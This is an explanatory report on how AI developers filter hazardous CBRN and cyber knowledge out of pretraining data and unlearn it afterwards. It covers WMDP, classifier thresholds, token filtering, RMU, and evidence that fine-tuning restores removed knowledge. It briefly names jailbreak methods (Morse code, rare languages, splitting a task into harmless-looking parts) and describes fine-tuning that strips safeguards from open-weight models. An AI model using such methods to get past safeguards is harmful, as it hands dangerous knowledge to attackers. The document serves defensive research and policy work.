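# Filtering and unlearning hazardous knowledge: what AI developers do and what regulators could require

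## What filtering and unlearning are, and where they fit among safeguards

Pretraining data filtering and unlearning are two ways to keep a language model from having knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Filtering removes selected documents, or parts of documents, from the training text before training. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer has the knowledge, or at least no longer shows it. Most users have encountered a different safeguard, refusal, in which the model has the knowledge but does not provide it.

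The hazardous knowledge mostly concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A laboratory protocol for rebuilding a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence is an example of CBRN knowledge. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

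### How a model is made, and where each safeguard acts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn input text into output text. During training the model predicts pieces of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the predictions are wrong. Developers train models in stages.

AI developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining on this text then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model most of its knowledge. The result, called a base model, is not yet a usable assistant. In post-training, which takes far less computing power, developers refine the model by training it on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding it for good outputs (reinforcement learning). Finally, they build the model into a system with a chat window, web access and content filters,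 release it, and keep monitoring and updating it. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system.

A developer's statement that it filters its training data does not establish that it removed weapons knowledge, because developers also filter to remove duplicates, private data and copyrighted text. For example, Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that it used several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication, in developing its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model.

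The table shows where the main safeguards act.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What the developer does | What remains in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Before pretraining | Removes selected documents or passages from the training text | Little of the targeted knowledge, if the filter caught it and the remaining text does not imply it |
| Withheld training | Post-training | Leaves out tasks that would build a dangerous skill, such as exploit-writing exercises | Whatever skill comes from pretraining and general ability |
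| Unlearning | Usually after pretraining, before release | Trains or edits the model to suppress a chosen field of knowledge | Uncertain: the knowledge may be gone or only hidden |
| Refusal training | Post-training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | The knowledge, intact |
| Input and output classifiers | Deployment | Runs separate software that screens requests and answers | The knowledge, intact |
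| Access control | Deployment | Checks who the users are and gives some of them more than others | The knowledge, intact |

In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, categorizes filtering and unlearning as "capability limitation", refusal training as "behavioral alignment", and classifiers as "detection and intervention".

Withheld training does not change the pretraining text. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that it had not optimized the model for cyber capabilities, and that any cyber skill the model showed likely came from its general capabilities, not targeted training. Withholding targeted training therefore limits a skill without necessarily preventing a model from acquiring some of it.

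Developers usually combine several of these measures so that if one fails, another may still stop the harm. They call this defence in depth. The practical value of filtering or unlearning therefore depends on what it adds to the other measures, and on when those measures are missing.

### Why remove knowledge from a model that can refuse

A determined user can get past a model's refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model comply with a request it would normally decline. People have written harmful requests in Morse code or in languages that appear rarely in the training data, such as Swahili, and have split a dangerous task into several questions that each look harmless. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers train models against known attacks, and many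 current models resist most of the older ones, but attackers keep finding new ones.

A model without hazardous knowledge could reveal much less of use to an attacker. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that someone who asks for help with a bomb will get little of use from a model that lacks knowledge of bomb-making, even if it answers every request.

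Theft is another reason, because a thief who runs a copy of a model on private hardware escapes the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes its weights worth stealing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

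The case for filtering and unlearning is strongest for open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why the usual safeguards do little for these models. Users can switch off any filter that runs outside the model. Refusals are part of the weights, but users can remove them by further training, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. The developer cannot see how people use the copies and cannot recall them. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o, a closed model, excessively flattering, and went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same for people's copies of gpt-oss-120b, which has had more than 3 million downloads a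 month.

Retraining can also put removed knowledge back. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to restore a capability or remove safety behaviour, and a safeguard is tamper-resistant to the degree that undoing it takes compute, data and skill. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome. The question is then how hard the knowledge is to restore, which depends on the attacker the developer has in mind. A state laboratory with its own virologists and data could overcome safeguards that would stop a novice with a rented computer.

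A model can also get missing knowledge without retraining. A user can paste a scientific paper into the prompt, or a search tool can fetch one. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may piece together something dangerous from harmless text, such as general chemistry and unrelated optimization techniques. For these reasons, the Forum recommends using filtering together with other safeguards.

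### The same knowledge serves medicine and defence

The main objection to both methods is that much of the knowledge they target is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Text about pathogens and biological sequences helps a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone modify a pathogen. A security engineer needs to understand the same software flaws as an intruder. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such material would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security.

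Filtering and unlearning both depend on where the developer draws the line between knowledge to remove, which researchers call the forget domain, and knowledge to keep, the retain domain. In biology the two are very close. Viral vectors, for example, are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, and they are useful in gene therapy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) nevertheless treats them as hazardous, on the grounds that wide public access to the details would bring little value and could do harm. A scientist at a small gene-therapy company might well disagree. Filtering cannot settle this dispute, which is partly about facts and partly about whose inconvenience counts.

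Developers can reduce the trade-off by giving different users different models. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned version to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. For models that a company hosts itself, EleutherAI proposes training the model without the dual-use material, then letting it search a database of that material only for trusted users.

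Anthropic makes a similar division with safeguards that act at deployment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Deployment safeguards also burden legitimate users, but a developer can adjust them quickly. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, switched to a less capable model after some biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. A mistake in a pretraining filter is much harder to correct. Casper and colleagues point out that it may only become apparent at the end of a long training run, and that fixing it may mean retraining from scratch.

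### WMDP, the common yardstick

Showing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge requires testing for it, but a public test made of dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is an attempt to avoid this problem. The published version, described by Li and colleagues, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. An earlier version had 4,157, a number that is still sometimes cited. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. One sample question in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the version in a UK government library of model tests, asks which of four proteins might make a bacterium more harmful.

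WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The first is general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. At the other extreme are recipes for actual weapons, which are too sensitive to print. WMDP covers the level in between, which includes expert virology and reverse engineering of software. Its questions test knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous kind. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload and a way to trigger it, so some questions cover parts like these. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed material that was sensitive or under export control, including 122 biosecurity questions.

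A model that scores badly on WMDP probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but one that scores well is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The benchmark has no radiological or nuclear section, so WMDP alone cannot support a claim about all "CBRN knowledge". Its creators ran unlearning experiments on biology and cybersecurity but left out chemistry, which WMDP also tests, because they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

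### Thresholds, safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for handling severe risks from its most capable models; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes such frameworks as setting points at which a developer may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient safeguards.

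A capability threshold is a point of this kind, defined by what a model can do. For example, a developer might commit to tightening security, restricting deployment and monitoring use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy CBRN weapons. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in those of nine developers.

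A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests and safeguards. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is an example.

Developers usually train a model, test whether it has crossed a threshold, and then apply safeguards. They can apply refusal training, classifiers and unlearning after the test, but filtering fits this sequence awkwardly because they have to choose the training text before there is a model to test. A company that wants to filter must either act on a forecast of what the model will be able to do or filter routinely.

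### A short history

Unlearning began as privacy research, with methods for erasing particular records or facts from a trained model to comply with data-protection law. In March 2024 Li and colleagues applied the idea to whole fields of hazardous knowledge, releasing the WMDP benchmark and an unlearning method. They preferred unlearning to filtering, which other researchers had proposed in 2021, partly because a user could restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, whereas the provider of a closed model could apply unlearning again before serving the fine-tuned model. By the summer of 2025 some researchers had come to favour filtering. That August, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models. A week later, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025)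 reported Anthropic's filtering experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, arguing that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. OpenAI reported filtering in the model card for gpt-oss at about the same time. Policy texts have since taken up both methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists them among technical safeguards, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names training data curation and tamper-resistant unlearning as research priorities for open-weight models.

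## How hazardous text is filtered out of pretraining data

A developer filtering pretraining data first has to decide what counts as hazardous and find labelled examples of it. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then scores every document in the corpus, and the developer discards those that score above a chosen threshold. The developer then trains a model on the remaining text, which is the expensive part, and preferably a second model on the unfiltered text to see what the filter changed. Chen and colleagues took all of these steps at Anthropic in 2025 to filter out CBRN knowledge.

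### Defining the target

Safety filtering does not necessarily remove weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for duplicate text, personal data and sexual content under safety, and filters for individual harms are still to come.

A usable definition of hazardous text specifies what it includes and excludes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their forget domain includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology, but excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and health policy. They based this division mostly on the topics in the medical exams they later used as tests, so the filter matched the tests.

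No public exam tests weapons knowledge directly, and there are only proxies like WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* adopted WMDP's boundary between hazardous and harmless knowledge and left open where a real developer should draw it. Chen and colleagues wrote a set of rules, which they call a constitution, describing which CBRN content is harmful.

Casper and colleagues think existing results suggest that filtering out a whole field of science creates a more durable safeguard than filtering out a niche topic. But a broad definition of hazardous text also removes more of the information that doctors and biologists need.

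Even a careful definition of hazardous text describes only its subject, but the developer cares about its effect on the model. Some documents may improve a dangerous skill without discussing the dangerous subject, and a classifier that detects the subject will miss them. In principle, a developer could instead estimate each document's influence on the finished model and remove the most influential ones. Both Anthropic's team and Rathi and Radford list this as future work.

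### Finding labelled examples

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had a language model write some. For the harmless set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the harmful set, a version of the same model without refusal training answered questions from WMDP. This method is quick and cheap, but unlike most web pages, every document it produces reads like a model answering an exam question.

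Expert labels are better but cover fewer kinds of text. *Deep Ignorance* started from 24,453 biology papers that WMDP's developers had marked as hazardous and 66,360 papers on general biology. The general papers matter because a classifier trained only on hazardous biology and unrelated text, such as sports news, may learn to flag all biology. Hazardous knowledge can also appear outside papers, so *Deep Ignorance* used one model to rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and another to label about 75,000 ordinary web documents.

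### Choosing a classifier

Anthropic's team compared six methods, counting two versions of the one called holdout loss.

| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model, trained further on labelled harmful and harmless text, judges it | Low enough to scan a whole corpus |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges it against the written rules | Too high for a whole corpus |
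| Holdout loss (two versions) | Compares how well an ordinary model and one specialised in CBRN text predict it; a big advantage for the specialist suggests CBRN content | High, since it also uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | Adds up learned weights for words and word pairs | Orders of magnitude below the small language model |
| Named entities | Measures how densely terms from a list of harmful names appear | Lowest |

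They scored all but the last of the classifiers on the synthetic documents. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a perfect classifier scores 1. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94.

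Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the entire corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned it with the small fine-tuned classifier. They then pretrained models on data filtered in three ways: with the fine-tuned classifier alone, with that classifier and the named-entity list flagging text in parallel, and with a two-step filter that added the prompted classifier. The named-entity list brought no consistent improvement. The two-step filter did even worse, because the model trained on its output scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

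The classifier that scored best on synthetic documents made the filter useless on real pretraining data. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, so the test ranked the classifiers on unrepresentative text. Harm may also be too subtle to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn distinctions from examples even if nobody has put those distinctions into words. They did not test these explanations separately. They chose to use the fine-tuned classifier alone, and when they read samples of the text it had flagged, they found the kind of CBRN content they wanted to remove. This is some evidence that the classifier is precise, but it doesn't show how much hazardous text the classifier missed, because they read only flagged text.

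### Setting a threshold when the target is rare

An F1 score from a test set is also a poor guide to how many harmless documents a filter will remove, because hazardous text is much rarer in a real corpus than in the test set. In an invented example, a corpus has 400 million documents, of which 40,000 (1 in 10,000) are hazardous. The filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore removes 38,000 hazardous documents and misses 2,000, but it also removes about 4 million harmless documents, more than 100 for each hazardous one removed.

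This classifier's precision in the corpus is below 1%, although it is excellent by the usual measure. On a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, its precision would be 99% and its F1 about 0.97, higher than either of Anthropic's two best classifiers.

The next table shows how the outcome changes under other invented settings.

| Setting | Hazardous removed | Hazardous missed | Harmless removed |
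|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 38,000 | 2,000 | 4 million |
| Higher threshold (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 32,000 | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| Lower threshold (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 39,600 | 400 | 20 million |
| Keyword pass first, then the original classifier | 37,240 | 2,760 | 336,000 |

The higher threshold keeps nine-tenths of the harmless documents that the lower one wrongly removes, but lets through four times as many hazardous ones. The keyword pass assumes a word list that sends 8.4% of documents on to the classifier, including 98% of the hazardous ones. This reduces computation, because the classifier reads 34 million documents instead of 400 million. The estimate of how many harmless documents the keyword pass spares is optimistic, because it assumes that the classifier still wrongly flags only 1% of what it reads. The classifier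 is likely to make more mistakes on documents full of virology terms. If all 4 million of its original mistakes contain the keywords, the first pass spares none of them.

*Deep Ignorance* filtered a corpus of about 410 million documents with a list of 6,178 terms and cleared the 91.58% that contained fewer than two of them. In tests, the list flagged 98% of hazardous documents, and 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The second figure was presumably far lower in the full corpus, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous. The most compute-intensive version of the filtering, in which a classifier read every document the list flagged, took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

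How strict a filter should be depends on whether it is worse to remove harmless text or to keep hazardous text. The same team preferred to remove too much, and set one classifier's threshold at 0.0105, removing any document with a passage that scored higher. Anthropic's team chose 0.939. Different classifiers spread their scores differently, so these numbers don't show which filter was stricter. A threshold is informative only alongside the recall and precision it produces, or at least the share of text it removes. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, set its threshold by volume, removing the documents with the most medical content until these made up 20% of the corpus.

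Reading documents by hand is a very poor way to find what a filter missed, because so few hazardous documents remain. In the first illustration, 2,000 are left among 396 million, about five per million. An auditor who read 100,000 of the remaining documents at random would most likely find none. Labelled test sets give some idea of recall, but only for the kinds of document they include. The remaining way to check the filter is to train a model on the filtered data and test what it knows.

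### Replacing what the filter removed

In the first illustration, the filter removes only 1% of the text, but the documents it wrongly flags will mostly be about biology, chemistry and medicine. The filtered corpus therefore has less ordinary science as well as less hazardous science.

The simplest option after filtering is to accept a smaller corpus, which is reasonable when text is plentiful. But a comparison with an unfiltered model then can't separate the effect of removing hazardous text from the effect of training on less text. Chen and colleagues avoided this by building the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool, so that both datasets had the same number of examples. In one *Deep Ignorance* configuration, the replacements were documents that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had then approved. These documents contain a lot of legitimate science, so adding them keeps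 science's share of the corpus roughly constant. However, they are also the documents most likely to include hazardous text that the classifier missed.

Topping up becomes harder when a developer has already used most of the good text available. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, in experiments with abundant compute and scarce data, not filtering eventually worked best. The paper studied filters for quality rather than hazards, but it suggests that losing 20 million harmless documents will hurt a developer more if it has more compute than text.

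A developer can also leave the text in and annotate it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares a model trained on filtered data with models trained on the same documents in the same order, with reflections added to selected documents. Annotation avoids the replacement problem and may shape how a model behaves, but it is a poor way to remove knowledge because the model still trains on the text. Chen and colleagues make this objection to a related technique, putting quality labels in front of documents. They argue that the model still learns the harmful material and that a jailbreak may bring it out.

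### Retraining and comparing paired models

Researchers train paired models identically except for the filter, so the difference in their scores shows the filter's effect. A low score from a filtered model alone would prove little, because a small model might have scored badly even without filtering.

Chen and colleagues trained such pairs from scratch and used WMDP questions to test them for harmful knowledge. To check whether filtering had harmed other abilities, they also tested the models on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU. They expected an overly aggressive filter to lower the chemistry and biology scores first.

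At the 0.939 threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8% in models that Anthropic describes only as medium-sized. The unfiltered model beat the 25% expected from guessing by 8.7 points, and the filtered one by 5.8. Anthropic's headline figure, a 33% reduction, is the drop from the first margin to the second. A model would score 33.7% if it reliably answered 11.6% of the questions correctly and guessed the rest, and 30.8% if it reliably answered 7.7% correctly.

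None of the tests of harmless ability showed a significant drop at that threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. The fall in harmful accuracy is also larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score. But because the initial margin was so small, moving both scores by 0.4 points in opposite directions would put the reduction anywhere from about 25% to 41%. The team also picked the threshold after seeing results for several, which may slightly inflate the reported reduction.

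The larger limitation is that the unfiltered model had learned very little of the material. The experiment shows that a classifier can find documents that matter for WMDP and that removing them does little visible harm elsewhere, but not how much filtering would lower the score of a frontier model that answers most WMDP questions correctly. Even with this model, two-thirds of the margin remained after filtering, either because the classifier missed documents or because general science was enough to answer some of the questions.

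A paired comparison can also miss gaps in the filter if the same classifier selects both the text to remove and the text for the test. A subfield the classifier does not recognise would stay in the training data and never appear in the test. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this risk in their setup and supplement their classifier-selected test documents with outside corpora and medical exams.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

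Removing whole documents is crude because a long article on farming may contain only two sentences about a pathogen, and the developer has to keep those sentences or lose the whole article. The sentences can matter, since a model can learn from fragments spread across many documents. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. In their corpus of educational web pages, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so filtering out whole documents needlessly removed the other half.

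Researchers have tested two ways of filtering individual tokens. With loss masking, the model sees the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also masks the loss, but replaces the token with a "hidden" marker so the model never sees the word. Masking keeps the surrounding sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about a word it can see. In the researchers' tests, removal suppressed more hazardous knowledge.

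Labelling tokens takes more work than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford found 600 medical features in an existing model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". This took too much compute to run on the full corpus, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of each token. That context is needed to distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus.

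The models tested had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. Both methods had more effect in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute.

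Testing the models on predicting medical text favours the filter, because the filter directly removes training on that task. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects and a slight loss in biology for token filtering. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking answered that the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media.

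Removing medical tokens from the pretraining data made it easier to teach a model when to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model generalised badly from the same training and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

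#### Noisy labels

The token classifier had an error rate of about 11%, measured against the automatic labels. When Rathi and Radford made it worse by flipping labels at random, even small increases in error weakened the filter substantially. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold so that it catches nearly all the unwanted text, then training a larger model, which can learn the wanted subjects from what remains. However, the model loses some ability in all subjects.

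Coarse labels did less harm. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for each token. Token classifiers could also outperform the weaker classifier that supplied their labels, while document classifiers did not. This is encouraging for weapons-related fields, where good labels are hard to get. However, randomly flipped labels are a mild form of error. A real classifier is more likely to miss an entire subfield, and correct labels elsewhere don't make up for that.

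#### The limits of medicine as a proxy

Medicine is a large, well-labelled subject that makes up a sizeable part of the corpus, whereas hazardous weapons knowledge is rare and experts disagree about what it includes. A few documents may contain most of the dangerous information. Rathi and Radford also relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, an advantage that is smaller for frontier developers. They warn that the trend with scale could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

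The factor of 7,000 measures how far behind the filtered model is, not how much protection filtering gives, because catching up can take much less training than starting again. Glarou and Jaggi compared the two kinds of filter on the same medical proxy in a model with about 1 billion parameters. Undoing token filtering took only 2.2 times as much medical text as undoing document filtering, and both amounts were tiny compared with the text used in pretraining.

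### How removed knowledge returns

A filter covers only the text that passes through it, and developers keep adding text from other sources.

**Later training stages.** Many developers finish pretraining with a shorter phase on higher-quality text, often called annealing or midtraining. This text can contain more science than the earlier web pages. In *Deep Ignorance*, academic sources and Wikipedia made up about 30% of the final-phase text, and the keyword list flagged a larger share of documents in that phase than in the main corpus. A developer who filters only the main corpus may therefore teach the model the removed material in the final phase. Filtering only the final phase also works badly. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Post-training data needs the same check, since worked biology problems can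 contain facts that the filter removed from the web pages.

**Synthetic data.** Text written by an unfiltered model can contain any hazardous knowledge that model has. Deliberately false text can also cause problems. *Deep Ignorance* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite hazardous biology papers with incorrect content, hoping to make its filtered models even more ignorant. Training on the rewritten papers often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions instead. The study suggests that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the multiple-choice test, so the scores may overstate how much real knowledge returned. A developer who sees such a rise cannot easily tell whether the model has gained hazardous knowledge or is exploiting the test.

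**Other languages.** A keyword list drawn from English papers will match little in a Russian or Chinese paper on the same experiment except Latin species names and some abbreviations. The *Deep Ignorance* corpus was in English, so its results don't show how well filtering works in other languages. Casper and colleagues list filtering across languages, images and other media among the open problems. A developer with a multilingual corpus needs labelled examples and measured recall for each major language, because a model may be able to answer in English using information from training text in another language.

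**Code.** Software for analysing genetic sequences or running laboratory equipment can record a method in its comments and commands, which look unlike the papers and articles on which developers train their classifiers. Chen and colleagues tested coding only as an ability that filtering should preserve. The problem is more direct in cybersecurity, where the hazardous knowledge is often code itself. A filter for one field also does not automatically cover another. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, used WMDP's collection of cyberattack documents to train its classifier on what text to keep.

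## Removing or isolating knowledge after or during training

Developers filter data before training, so filtering can't change a model that is already trained. It also produces only one version of the model, which lacks hazardous knowledge that a vaccine laboratory might need. Unlearning tries to remove such knowledge from a finished model. Other methods act during training, either by steering hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that the developer can later delete or by training the model against it.

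### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) with WMDP in 2024, and researchers still compare new methods against it. RMU acts on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next. It scrambles these numbers when the text is hazardous and is meant to leave them unchanged otherwise.

The developer collects forget text and retain text, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, and picks one layer to work on. The developer also draws a random direction u, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, which stays fixed throughout. Further training then adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

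total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget text

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain text

Here h(t) is the activation for token t in the model being changed, h₀(t) is the activation for the same token in the frozen copy, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The forget loss is zero when every hazardous token produces the same meaningless activation, c·u, and the retain loss is zero when every harmless token produces the same activation as in the frozen copy. The constant α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss.

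The constant c sets the size of the meaningless activation. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations from earlier layers, so the model has trouble following text about, say, rebuilding a virus. Finding a good c takes trial and error at each layer. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) proposes Adaptive RMU, which automatically sets the size as a multiple of the size of the original model's activation for the same text.

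RMU takes little compute because it changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. For the forget text, Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, not the WMDP questions. They had also gathered ordinary biology and computing text for the model to retain, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, which were less likely to restore the removed knowledge. As a result, the training did not mark the boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology.

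### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. The table gives accuracy before and after, in percent. Guessing scores 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

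These results were much better than those of earlier unlearning methods. On Zephyr-7B, the best of three older methods left biology accuracy at 43.8% and lowered general knowledge accuracy by seven points. RMU reduced general knowledge only slightly overall, but the loss was concentrated in neighbouring subjects. Accuracy fell steeply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are introductory and mostly harmless.

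The team also looked for knowledge that the model might still hold but not show in its answers. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks, tested on only one question from each field, got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Li and colleagues wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

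### Why the knowledge is probably still there

If unlearning had erased the knowledge, training a model on unrelated text would not restore it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to three recent open-weight models, then fine-tuned them on up to 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science parts removed. The last column below shows the share of RMU's reduction that remained after fine-tuning.

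| Model and WMDP section | Original | After RMU | After fine-tuning | Reduction that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 13% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 56% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 33% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 63% |

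The recovered biology knowledge is very unlikely to have come from the new training data, so most of it must have still been in the weights. Nobody in this experiment was attacking the models, so a company that fine-tuned one of them for customer service could have restored the knowledge by accident. The cybersecurity results are less clear. Some of that knowledge may have been removed, or longer training might have restored more of it.

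Earlier researchers had reached similar conclusions. Jin and colleagues credit Doshi and Stickland (2024) with showing that fine-tuning on unrelated data restores unlearned knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) and Łucki and colleagues (2025) examined deliberate attacks on unlearning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work as showing that jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo unlearning with negligible computing power.

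The failure of the 2024 probes is compatible with this. A probe reads the activations that the scrambled layers produce, so it mainly tests whether the scrambling works. It cannot show what the later layers, which RMU never changed, would do without the scrambling.

Even without any retraining, multiple-choice scores can also overstate how much unlearning has achieved. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) tested an RMU-treated Qwen2.5-14B on WMDP biology questions without the answer options. It answered 8.4% correctly, compared with 42.7% for the original model. But it almost never refused, and its wrong answers sometimes contained usable material. At least one of three AI judges found actionable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its responses. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were actionable, the figure was 38.7%, compared with 88.7% for the original model. RMU reduced the hazard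 considerably, but by less than a near-chance WMDP score would suggest.

Some researchers try to make unlearning last by training the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Jin and colleagues object that the knowledge is still in the weights the developer releases. They propose putting it in weights the developer can withhold.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

In ordinary training, every document can adjust every weight, so knowledge of virology spreads through the whole network. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, blocks some of these adjustments so that chosen text changes only a chosen part of the network. The developer can then delete that part. Shilov and colleagues applied a version of it to pretraining in 2025.

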